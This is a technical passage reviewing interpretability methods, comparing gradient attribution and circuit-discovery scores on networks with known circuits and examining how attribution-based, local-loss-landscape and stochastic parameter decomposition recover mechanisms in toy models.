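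Each network has two versions that differ only in the last step. For each atom, the network multiplies several features to get a number p, which is positive only if all the features are on. One version outputs the largest p in the molecule. If only one atom has a positive p, the other version outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − p), the same saturating function as in the earlier example.

| Method | Mean AUROC, largest p | Mean AUROC, saturating output |
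|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Gradient × input does no better than chance on the saturating version because the output is flat at the actual input, so every atom scores zero. On the other version, it is less accurate when a molecule contains the pattern more than once, because the derivative is then nonzero for only one copy.

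On the saturating version, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. It did worst on Pattern 4, where 173 of 1,137 molecules had an imperfect ranking. This pattern includes a nitrogen atom bonded to three carbons. In the molecule that Matuszek and colleagues examined most closely, the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour, a methyl group that isn't part of the pattern. The methyl's carbon scored higher than two atoms that are. The error arises as follows:

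1. A message from a carbon to the nitrogen is the product of three numbers, one each for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond. All three are 1 in the actual molecule. At a fraction α of the way from the zero baseline, each is α, so the message is α³.
2. One feature detects a nitrogen with at least four carbon neighbours. It adds the four messages and subtracts 3, which gives ReLU(4α³ − 3). This stays at zero until α is about 0.91.
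3. Beyond that point, a small increase in the methyl's carbon entry raises the feature, at a rate of α². The increase can then travel through the remaining layers to the output. The methyl's gradient rises sharply at about α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98.
4. At α = 1 the output is saturated and the gradient is zero again. But integrated gradients averages over the whole path, so the spike gives the methyl a positive score.

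Removing the methyl from the actual molecule has no effect, because the nitrogen then has three carbon neighbours and a separate circuit for that case produces the same answer. But a partly present methyl can lower the output to zero, because even a weak signal from the four-carbon feature switches off the three-carbon circuit before the four-carbon circuit is strong enough to replace it. The path from the baseline passes through such inputs, although no real molecule contains part of an atom.

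Calling this score an error assumes that an explanation should include only the atoms the network's rule requires. The rule doesn't require the methyl, but the methyl determines which of the two circuits produces the answer. A researcher tracing the computation might want to know that, but couldn't learn it from the score alone.

### Transformers with an imposed circuit

Tests on hand-built networks evaluate attribution scores for inputs. To test scores for internal connections, Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the transformers they had trained to implement compiled Tracr programs. This time, AUROC measured how well the scores separated connections inside the known circuit from those outside it.

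The exact method in the comparison was ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a one-by-one search like the one tested on the OR gate. The comparison also included edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to connections, and a variant that uses integrated gradients. Two other methods trained masks over heads or connections.

A randomly chosen ACDC result was better than a randomly chosen result from plain edge attribution patching about 91 per cent of the time. ACDC was better than the integrated-gradient variant only 56 per cent of the time, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude that the variant is as good as ACDC on these tasks. The small difference is consistent with that conclusion, but a non-significant test on 16 networks can't establish that the two methods are equally good.

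They found that the gradients in these networks were very small and suggest that this may be because each network was trained until it matched its circuit perfectly. The output measure probably contributed. For the 14 classification tasks, the gradient methods used cross-entropy, an error measure that flattens out as a network becomes certain of the right answer. This resembles the problem with KL divergence. But shrinking all the gradients by the same factor wouldn't change a ranking, so they must have shrunk unevenly or become small enough for other errors to dominate.

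The circuits imposed by training also seem harder to find than the compiled ones. On all but five tasks, ACDC separated the right connections from the rest at least as well in the original Tracr networks as in the trained versions. A method may therefore do worse on trained networks than its results on compiled ones suggest.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) got a very different result for exact ablation in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained one transformer to implement a known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, as in the John and Mary example. They also tested ordinary language models on the same task. Those models have no known circuit, so the researchers measured how far the behaviour of the selected connections was from the full model's, averaged over ten circuit sizes. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

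| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients along the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

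Exact patching was the best of these methods on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each connection separately, which may poorly predict the effect of removing many at once. Fewer examples would add noise, but noise should move the AUROC towards 0.5, and exact patching scored 0.28. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.72, so something systematic was probably wrong. It is hard to tell what from only one network, where even random scores averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5.

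Like the other method, ACDC uses exact ablations, but it leaves earlier removals in place, so it partly accounts for how connections work together. This may explain more of its success than the exact ablations do.

On the known circuit, averaging the gradient helped when researchers interpolated the activations but not when they interpolated the inputs. On Qwen-2.5, both versions were far better than the plain estimate. Exact methods remain slow. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours to find a circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large, while edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradient variant took less than ten seconds.

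Newer methods use the same benchmark. Edin and colleagues used it to test a modified backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also changes how the gradient is computed, and reports good results for connections in Llama 3.1 models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains its scores, extends the benchmark to neurons and other small parts, and retunes gradient × input and integrated gradients before comparing them with its own method. Reproducing a language model's behaviour is weaker evidence than recovering a known circuit, because a set of connections can give the right outputs without being the mechanism the full model uses.

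### Reversing and sorting lists

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on lists of 8 to 11. Each network has four layers, each with four attention heads and one block of neurons, for a total of 20 parts. Ye ranked the parts by a gradient score and by ablation, which measured how much accuracy fell after replacing a part's output with its mean. The ablation results are the standard of comparison because the networks' circuits are unknown.

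The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 across nine reversal networks but 0.27 across ten sorting networks, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero instead of the mean gave similar averages of 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

Ye attributes the low correlation in sorting to redundancy. Some parts had a high gradient rank and a low ablation rank. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than expected from the individual results, and concludes that gradient attribution can't detect this kind of redundancy.

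The correlations provide little evidence about gradient attribution in the usual sense, because the score doesn't include a displacement from a baseline. The score is the norm of the error's gradient with respect to a part's weights (the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives), adjusted for the number of weights. Ye acknowledges that it measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, and tests it because pruning methods often use it.

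In the two-neuron network that computes the larger of two numbers, at a = 3 and b = 1, the output's derivatives with respect to the three weights of h₁ are 1.5, 0.5 and 2, so their norm is about 2.55. After the earlier rescaling, which doubled the weights into h₁ and halved the weight out of it, the derivatives become 0.75, 0.25 and 4. The norm rises to about 4.08, although h₁'s effect and its activation × gradient score are both still 1.

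Differences in scale could explain part of the pattern Ye found across layers. In the sorting networks, gradient norms averaged 0.172 for heads in the second layer and 0.052 for those in the last. The second layer also contained 21 of the 35 heads that the gradient ranked much higher than ablation did. Repeating the comparison with a score that includes the displacement would test whether the pattern remains.

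The figure of 14 is also misleading because it divides the joint drop by the average drop for one part. Even if the effects only added up, removing several parts would cause a drop several times as large as removing one. The ten networks had 35 such heads, or 3.5 per network, so the expected joint drop is about 3.5 × 3.1 = 11 points. The actual drop was roughly four times that. This count excludes blocks of neurons, and including any would lower the ratio further.

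A factor of four is still large, and in one network joint removal cut accuracy from 73 per cent to zero, although single removals had almost no effect. In another network, however, single removals lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and joint removal by only 14, less than twice that average. Accuracy is also an awkward measure for detecting redundancy, because an answer counts only if the whole list is correct. Several small disturbances that change no answers separately can make an answer wrong when combined, even if the parts have different functions.

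Ye selected the parts by the disagreement between their gradient and ablation ranks, so parts with a high gradient rank and a much lower ablation rank will tend to have small effects when removed singly. Their joint effect is more informative, and it partly supports the gradient ranking. In a separate test that removed up to two parts of each kind from the sorting networks, removing the parts that the gradient had supposedly overrated lowered performance by 25.4 points, while removing those it had supposedly underrated lowered it by 13.9. Single ablation may have underrated the first group more than the gradient overrated it.

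### Why a method works on one network and fails on another

How a network carries out a task seems to affect attribution accuracy more than the task itself does. Matuszek and colleagues built a second detector for Pattern 12, one of their simplest patterns, using six layers instead of the original one. The extra layers mostly pass features along unchanged, but each multiplies them by a signal from neighbouring atoms. That signal is 1 for any bonded atom in a real molecule, so it doesn't affect the answer. On integrated gradients' path from the baseline, however, the signal is less than 1, so irrelevant neighbours receive part of the score. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules for the original network, but in only 7.6 per cent of them for the new one.

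Gradient × input works best when each part adds a roughly fixed amount to a total and the output still responds to that total at the actual input, as in the counting network. Integrated gradients can also handle an output that has levelled off, as long as irrelevant parts have no influence along the path. The subsequence counters mostly meet this condition, but the circuits for Pattern 4 and the longer detector for Pattern 12 do not.

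Both methods also need a baseline that removes one part of the input and changes nothing else. Zero fails as a baseline for the automaton network because it also resets the network's memory. It also fails for another network by Matuszek and colleagues, which has a more conventional design and detects fluorine together with a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. This network represents oxygen internally as a vector of zeros, so setting an oxygen atom's input to zero leaves its representation unchanged, and both methods miss it. They also miss the atom next to the fluorine, which must be present but adds nothing to the total. Their mean AUROC was 0.71, and neither ranked the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules.

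Someone who has written a network's weights can check these conditions directly. As Hao points out, researchers usually don't know what kind of computation a trained network performs, so they can't tell beforehand whether a method suits it.

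## Splitting the weights with gradient attribution

Most uses of gradient attribution rank parts of a network that were chosen in advance. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method of Braun and colleagues, also learns the parts. It splits a network's weights into components and, at every training step, uses gradient scores to select which components to keep on each input. This selection affects how the components are updated, so errors in the scores can change the components that APD learns.

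### The algorithm

Write θ for the vector of all the network's weights and P₁, P₂, … for the components, which start out random. Training aims to make them add up to θ (faithfulness), to make only a few of them necessary on any one input (minimality), and to make each of them simple (simplicity). The method leaves the biases whole and keeps them on every input. One training step on a batch of inputs goes as follows:

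1. Run the original network and compute the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. This takes one backward pass per output.
2. Score each component on each input.
3. Keep the highest-scoring components. The total is fixed for the batch, so one input may keep three components and another none.
4. For each input, add up the components it kept and run the network again with this sum as its weights.
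5. Adjust the components to reduce a weighted sum of three losses, one for each aim.

The score of component j on input x is

Aⱼ(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( Σᵢ Pⱼᵢ ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ )² ]

where fₒ is one of the network's d outputs and i runs over all the weights. The inner sum is gradient attribution for a whole component with a baseline of zero. Squaring it, averaging over the outputs and taking the root gives one number per component, without a sign.

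The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. The minimality loss is the distance between the outputs of the two runs. In some experiments it also compares the neurons' activations, because different computations can produce the same output.

The simplicity loss encourages low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix reads from. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Rank jumps between whole numbers, so it has no useful derivative. Braun and colleagues instead penalise each matrix's singular values, raised to a power p of at most 1. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along its separate directions. At p = 0.9, one singular value of 1 gives a penalty of 1 and two of ½ give a total penalty of 1.07, so concentrating a component in one direction lowers the penalty.

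The minimality and simplicity losses come from description length, the number of bits needed to describe the components the network used on an input. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits, and each rank of that component takes a further α bits. Merging two rank-one pieces into one component saves log₂ C bits on every input that uses both, and adds α bits on every input that uses only one. With 128 components and α = 7, merging shortens the total description if more inputs use both pieces than use only one. The researcher chooses α, so what counts as one mechanism depends partly on that choice. At α = 0, all the components merge back into the original network.

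In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), one of the developers describes how selection separates the components. If two components each hold some of the weights for the same feature, one will usually score slightly higher and be selected. Training then makes it better at reproducing the output alone, which raises its score on similar inputs. The same feedback could also entrench a component that was selected because of a bad estimate.

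### What counts as inactive

Reproducing the output with a few components is not enough to show that they are mechanisms. Suppose 99 specialist networks each do one of the original network's tasks but work quite differently inside. If their weights are the first 99 components and the hundredth is θ minus their sum, all 100 add up to θ and one specialist is enough for each task, but none of the components describes how the original network works.

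Braun and colleagues exclude this case by counting a component as inactive on an input only if removing any fraction of it, in any combination with the other inactive components, leaves the output roughly unchanged. The specialists fail this test because removing only the hundredth component leaves a sum of 99 unrelated networks.

Checking every combination is infeasible, so the scores serve as a substitute. But a score measures only the effect of the first small step in removing one component from the full network. As with the OR gate, two redundant components can both score zero even though the network needs at least one of them.

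### Components that span several layers

Euler's theorem implies that a component containing all the weights on a path through k layers scores k times its ablation effect, as in the chain of three weights. In the two-layer product y = v × w × x, with w = 2, v = 3 and x = 1, a component containing both weights scores 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, but removing it lowers the output by only 6.

APD uses the scores only to choose components, so multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't affect the choice. The choice can go wrong when components span different numbers of layers. Adding a direct connection with u = 10 to the example gives y = v × w × x + u × x. The two-layer path now contributes 6 to the output of 16 and the direct connection contributes 10, but their scores are 12 and 10. If only one component can stay, APD keeps the two-layer path, even though it contributes less, and training then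 pushes it to produce the whole 16. The simplicity loss has the opposite bias because it penalizes a component's rank in every layer, but the two biases may not cancel.

Braun and colleagues suggest integrated gradients as one possible improvement to the scores. Averaging the gradient as all the weights shrink to zero together corrects this example, giving the weaker path a score of 6 and the stronger path 10. It doesn't help if the stronger path also has two weights, each in a different component. Plain gradients then score those two components 10 each, against 12 for the weaker path. Averaging halves all three scores, so the weaker path still scores highest.

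It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In each of APD's test networks, the intended components all span roughly the same number of layers, so the tests could not have exposed the problem.

### Features in superposition

The simplest test was the toy model of superposition, a network that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It squeezes its inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them:

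x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one input feature. The features are rarely active (probability 0.05 each), so the network can give them overlapping directions. With five features in two dimensions, the directions often form a regular pentagon.

The intended decomposition has one component per feature, containing that feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere. When only one feature is active, the other columns multiply zeros at the input, and the ReLU removes most of the interference at the output, so the other components should be unnecessary. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition can't find this decomposition, because they produce at most as many components as the layer has dimensions.

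Braun and colleagues matched each column of W with the component whose corresponding column was closest to it in direction. They then compared the directions and lengths of the matched columns.

| Network | Mean cosine similarity | Mean length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means identical directions, so the directions are almost perfect. The lengths are 7 to 11 per cent too small, which Braun and colleagues call shrinkage. Since the components still add up to W, the missing part of each column must be in other components. The researchers suspect that the minimality and simplicity losses conflict here. The original network's output contains interference between features, and components trained to reproduce it pick up small amounts of one another's weights.

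These two measures do not test whether the features ended up in separate components, since a single component equal to W would score 1 on both. The evidence for separation comes from plots of the components. In the smaller network, each plot shows one feature.

For the smaller network, Braun and colleagues also had to change the method, computing the scores from the sum of the components instead of from the original network. This change did not help in other tests. Both sources give the same scores once the components add up to the original weights, so the change can only affect how training reaches that point. They attribute the need for it to the amount of interference in two dimensions, and describe training in this setting as very brittle.

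### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues next applied the method to the network from the first section that returns x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. On average, one input is active at a time. They hoped for 100 components, one per input, even though each neuron takes part in several functions. They started with 130 because some components permanently stop being selected for any input during training.

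To compare the result with the original network, they measured each neuron's contribution to each function by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads input i by how strongly it writes to output i. For every input, they found a component that used the same neurons in similar proportions, again with some shrinkage.

Ablation gives better evidence. Braun and colleagues removed a random half of the components, either keeping the ones responsible for the active inputs or making sure those were among the ones removed. Removing unrelated components changed the output only slightly, but removing the responsible ones raised the error a lot. This check doesn't use gradients, and it removes dozens of components at once, so it can detect failures that individual scores miss. However, it tests only complete removal, while the strict definition of inactivity also includes partial removal.

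The check also showed that some components wrongly included part of a second function. Removing one of these caused errors whenever the second function's input was active, so the errors formed two clusters.

Much of this mixing comes from the number of components kept. Braun and colleagues kept an average of 1.28 per input so that a batch would almost never contain more active inputs than components. The spare components made APD more likely to spread some functions over several components. When they allowed just one component on inputs with one active entry, the error was large for a noticeable minority of the functions. Training with an average of 1 reduced that problem, but more components then held two complete functions.

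### Two layers and a network built by hand

A two-layer version split the 50 neurons into two layers of 25, so that the network computed each function partly in each layer. APD again found components for single functions, with weights from both layers. The random-ablation check gave similar results, but more components held two functions than before. Limiting every component to rank one in each layer almost entirely solved both this problem and the spreading. However, using this limit assumes part of the result in advance, since a component for a single function needs only rank one.

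In those networks the expected components rest on an argument about what training produced. Braun and colleagues had firmer ground truth in a network whose weights they set by hand. Its inputs are a number x between 0 and 5 and four switches, each on with a probability of 0.05. Each switch turns on one function of the form

F(x) = a cos(bx + c) + d sin(ex + f) + g

with its own random constants, and the network outputs the sum of the functions that are on. Ten neurons approximate each function with straight segments. They are usually spread over both layers, and no neuron serves two functions, so the correct split of the weights is unambiguous.

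APD had more trouble here than with the trained networks. Small changes in the settings led to very different results, and the decomposition in the paper was cherry-picked from many runs. In that run, most of the weights in each component belonged to a single function. But some components had nonzero weights where the network has none, and two components had lost their output weights in one layer to other components. The outputs still matched the four functions almost perfectly, so a small minimality loss is weak evidence that the weights are in the right components.

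Braun and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Hand-written networks may be harder to decompose than trained ones, or the simplicity loss may be the cause, because it measures rank separately in each layer and so penalises a component for having a few weights alone in a layer. They wanted a method that does not depend on how a computation is arranged across layers, and they acknowledge that this one does.

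### How much tuning the results needed

Each target network had its own settings:

| Target network | Components kept per input | Active features per input | Weights on faithfulness, minimality and simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.211 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.7 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1 | 2 | 1, 10, 20 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1.28 | 1 | 1, 1, 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1.28 | 1 | 1, 2, 7 |
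| Four switched functions | 0.2217 | 0.2 | 0.1, 5, 5 |

Braun and colleagues report that the weights on the losses significantly influenced the outcome, that the number of components kept had a smaller effect, and that changing the learning rate, batch size or training length made little difference. They knew how many features were active in each network, which helps in choosing how many components to keep, but nobody would know that number for a language model.

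The second row is odd. Each input has two active features and one component to cover them, so training favors components that hold two features each. The measures of direction and length would not detect this.

This dependence on tuning weakens the evidence for the method. If a researcher adjusts the settings until the expected components appear, the result shows that the losses can produce the right answer, but not that they would for someone who didn't already know it. Braun and colleagues hope the problem will shrink in larger networks, since they had less trouble with their larger toy models. However, each component is as long as the full list of weights, so in the worst case storage grows with the square of the number of weights.

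These tests also provide little evidence about the gradient scores themselves. None of the networks contains attention, so a saturated softmax could not interfere with the scores. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) later wrote in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD had recovered the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings, and they replaced the gradient scores with learned ones.

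### What the hundred components correspond to

Braun and colleagues used the term "compressed computation" for computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Another problem with the results on compressed computation is that the network probably wasn't computing 100 functions, because its advantage came from the leak through its residual connection. Bhagat and colleagues give a short derivation of what the leak adds to the task.

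Let E be the fixed random matrix that writes the 100 inputs into the 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Its transpose reads the outputs back, so the residual connection alone delivers EᵀEx. The target is x + ReLU(x), which leaves the neurons to supply

x + ReLU(x) − EᵀEx = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

and I is the identity matrix. M would be zero if there were no leak. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, its entries off the diagonal are typically about 0.03 in size.

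The benchmark is a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. For an active input, an ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.083. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with random versions of M, varying the size of its entries. The error fell steadily as the entries grew to about 0.03 and rose when they became much larger.

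A simplified version of the problem suggests why an extra task lowers the error. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the linear part of what the neurons must supply is (½I + M)x. Fifty neurons can represent at most 50 directions of a linear map. Without M, all directions matter equally, so leaving out any 50 adds the same error. Adding M makes some directions stronger and others weaker, and the network can leave out the weak ones.

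The trained weights are consistent with this explanation. The neurons read from and write to directions that lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space where M has positive eigenvalues and strengthens the signal. The network preserves about 50 directions well and strongly weakens the others. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights directly from a factorisation of M, without training on the task. These weights beat the benchmark for a range of leak sizes but did not match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

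This undermines the ground truth more than it does the ablation results. Braun and colleagues expected one component per function because they believed the network had learned all 100 functions. The random-ablation check doesn't rely on that belief, and it still shows that removing other inputs' components mostly preserves the output on a given input.

But a split by input reveals less about the algorithm than it seemed to. When one input is active, only its column of first-layer weights multiplies a nonzero value, apart from the small overlaps, so the first layer of any network with sparse inputs can be split this way, whatever the network computes. The minimality loss is also lower for this split than for one along the 50 directions that Bhagat and colleagues found, because a single input overlaps with many of those directions and would need many components. Sparse inputs don't guarantee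 that the second layer can be split this way, so APD's success there is more informative.

In Filan's interview, Sharkey was undecided about whether a network has a true decomposition. He suggested that even when someone has designed the network, their account of it may be preferable only because it is shorter and simpler than other accurate ones. On that view, 100 components could still be a good description of this network. The test would then show that APD finds a compact description, which is a weaker claim than saying it recovers known mechanisms.

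Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote both the original paper and the critique, has since worked with Francisco Ferreira da Silva on a better test case. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors. Doubling an error multiplies its contribution to this loss by 16 instead of 4, so ignoring half of the functions produces a much larger loss. The same network learned all 100 functions about equally well with the fourth power, but still learned only 50 and ignored the rest with the usual squared error.

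The researchers also worked out most of the mechanism. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. The output weights approximately invert the input weights, which lets the network identify the active set. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's set of the same size, the strongest output was always the one that belonged to the new set. A simplified network, built from the list of sets and three fitted numbers, had a loss 13 per cent above that of the trained one, whereas ignoring half of the functions gave a loss about 28 times as high.

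Training can produce shared circuits on other tasks too. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and found that the networks spread each computation over as many neurons as possible.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and its successors on their network. It allows a more specific prediction than the original did, because a correct component should contain the weights into and out of one input's set of neurons. Some details, such as why the weights within a set vary, are still unexplained.

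### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) presents L3D, a method that looks for a small set of directions in weight space from which it can rebuild the gradient on any input. It doesn't use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component.

The gradient needs something to measure. As Syed and colleagues pointed out for attribution patching, a model's divergence from its own current output has a derivative of zero everywhere. L3D therefore pairs each input with another, randomly chosen one and measures the divergence between the two outputs. Let g be the gradient of this divergence with respect to the weights, with the second output held fixed. For each direction, which Chrisman and colleagues call a subnetwork, the method learns a vector uⱼ that detects it and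 a vector vⱼ of length 1 that rebuilds it:

sⱼ = uⱼ · g

g ≈ Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ

The sum includes only the subnetworks whose scores sⱼ have the largest absolute values. Training adjusts both sets of vectors to reduce the error in the rebuilt gradient.

The scores measure sensitivity because they don't include distance from a baseline. L3D therefore doesn't overcount components that span several layers, but its scores don't predict the effect of removing anything. The subnetworks also don't have to add up to the network's weights. Their lengths are fixed and their signs are arbitrary, so L3D could not reveal shrinkage like that in APD.

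Chrisman and colleagues tested it on four toy models, three of which have a clear expected answer of one subnetwork per input:

| Task | Hidden layers | Subnetworks | Error in the rebuilt gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return 5 inputs | One, 2 dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Return fixed weighted sums of 10 inputs | One, 5 dimensions | 10 | 6.4% |
| Square each of 5 inputs | Four, 10 neurons each | 5 | 32% |

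In all three tasks, each subnetwork corresponded to one input. On the first task, again the toy model of superposition, the directions were almost parallel to the network's own. The second task is harder because every input contributes to every output, so the subnetworks share weights. Multiplying the weights along each subnetwork's path recovered the coefficients of the sums with an r² of 0.92.

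The errors are harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19 per cent to interference between features, and much of the 32 per cent to keeping only a tenth of the scores. With five subnetworks, keeping a tenth leaves an average of half a subnetwork per input. The same limit applied to the first task, so interference may not fully explain its error. The task with ten subnetworks allowed an average of one per input and had the lowest error.

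The remaining toy model had 30 inputs that switched on in groups of five. L3D found one subnetwork for each of the six groups, as long as it started with a couple of extra subnetworks. Each group's circuit should have had rank five, but rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients almost as well, so the method identified which inputs belong together but not how complex their circuits are.

Gradients describe only small changes to the weights, so Chrisman and colleagues also tested larger ones. They moved the weights along one subnetwork's direction at a time and measured the outputs. In the toy model of superposition, this mostly affected the matching feature, and moving far enough switched that feature off completely. In the network that squares its inputs, large moves also changed other outputs, but by much less than the intended one. Moving along two directions at once had mostly independent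 effects. These results are stronger evidence that the directions control separate computations than the rebuilt gradients are.

They also tried the method on one block from each of two larger models, with 100 subnetworks per block and little tuning. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the reconstruction error was 40 per cent, but most subnetworks seemed to match something recognisable, such as the phrase "Once upon". In an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23 per cent, but many subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40 per cent were never used.

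Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that local gradients work as well as they do. They suspect that large networks have far more weights than they need, so the weights can move in many directions without affecting most outputs. The method depends on this slack, which a training algorithm that packed circuits together more tightly might remove.

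## Replacing the gradient with learned and adversarial ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced APD with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) because APD used too much memory, was sensitive to its settings and relied on gradient scores, which can be wrong. SPD addresses all three problems. During training, it removes random amounts of many components and compares the outputs, rather than using a derivative to predict the effect of removing a component.

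### From scores to permitted ablations

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each is the product of two vectors, V for the direction it reads from and U for the direction it writes to:

W ≈ Σ UVᵀ

A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so the method can handle superposition. Subcomponents are also smaller than APD components. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, a subcomponent of either matrix needs 1,050 numbers, while a full APD component has 100,000 weights. Researchers can later group subcomponents that are always active together.

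On every input, each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. At g = 1 the subcomponent always stays whole, and at g = 0 the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same for every combination of masks that this rule allows. This is APD's strict definition of an inactive component, which SPD now checks by sampling.

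Computing the importances exactly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict them. The only input to this network is a single number, which measures how strongly the current activations point along V. Training then minimises four losses:

- The subcomponents must add up to the original weights.
- The output must survive random masks on all the matrices at once.
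- The output must also survive random masks on one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
- The importances, each raised to a power p, should have a small sum. Without this loss, setting every importance to 1 would be a perfect solution.

SPD still learns by gradient descent. It takes derivatives in many partly ablated networks, whereas APD's scores used only the derivative at the full network. SPD can therefore learn from a drop in output that occurs only after half of a component has been ablated.

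### What causal importance measures

A part's causal importance is how much of it must remain, not how much the output changes without it. Three earlier examples show the difference. The last column of the table gives the lowest importances for which every permitted ablation leaves the output unchanged.

| Example | Gradient attribution | Effect of removing each part alone | Lowest causal importances |
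|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on x in the saturating function, at x = 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Weights on a and b in OR, both inputs on | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | any two that sum to 1 |
| The two hidden terms in XOR, both inputs on | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 1, 1 |

The saturating function stays at 1 until half of the weight is removed, so only half has to be kept. In XOR the hidden terms cancel, so removing both leaves the output at 0, but removing only one changes it. Both terms therefore need an importance of 1.

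For OR, gradient attribution and single ablation both suggest that either weight can be removed. SPD can't drop both, because half of the random draws would then lower the output. How it divides importance between them depends on p. The penalty is 1 for keeping one weight whole and 2 × (½)ᵖ for an even split. At p = 2 the even split has the lower penalty, 0.5. At p = 0.4 its penalty is 1.52, so the solution with the lowest penalty keeps one weight and drops the other, and the losses don't determine which. Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 1 or 2 in their toy models.

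They also note that a subcomponent can be causally important even if the output doesn't depend on it, because other parts may compensate for its loss. The weight that stays in OR is an example.

### Results on the toy models

On the toy model of superposition, SPD recovered the columns of the weight matrix more accurately than APD did. The harder version of the model adds an identity matrix in the middle, which passes the hidden values on unchanged.

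| Network | APD: cosine similarity, length ratio | SPD: cosine similarity, length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | – | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | – | 1.000, 1.031 |

The shrinkage has almost disappeared. The cosine similarities are also stronger evidence than they were for APD, where a single component equal to the whole matrix would have scored 1. All the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along the same line, so one subcomponent can't match five columns that point to the corners of a pentagon.

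Every input uses the whole identity matrix, so it should count as one mechanism. Two dimensions have room for only two independent directions, so a piece that handled one of the five features would also respond to others and could not be removed safely. A method that selected only for rarely used pieces might still split the matrix into five, one per feature. Given 20 subcomponents per matrix, SPD used five for the features and two for the identity matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD failed on this model.

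The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Both split the first matrix into 100 pieces, one per input. APD also split the second matrix by input, but SPD found 50 subcomponents in it that were active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one mechanism of rank 50. They had not been sure beforehand which result was right, so this part of the test had no independent ground truth.

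The argument about dimensions favours SPD here. For each of 100 pieces to respond only to its own input's activations, the 100 sets of activations would have to be linearly independent, which is impossible with 50 neurons, so APD's split can only be approximate. The result for the first matrix is weaker evidence for either method, because sparse inputs allow that split regardless of what the network computes. SPD also started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix in this test.

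SPD is also sensitive to one setting, the weight on the importance loss. Several subcomponents of the first matrix became active for one input when the weight was too low, and the second matrix split into roughly one piece per input when it was too high, much as in APD. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) later found that this splitting largely disappears if masks can't fall below zero, as they could in the original version.

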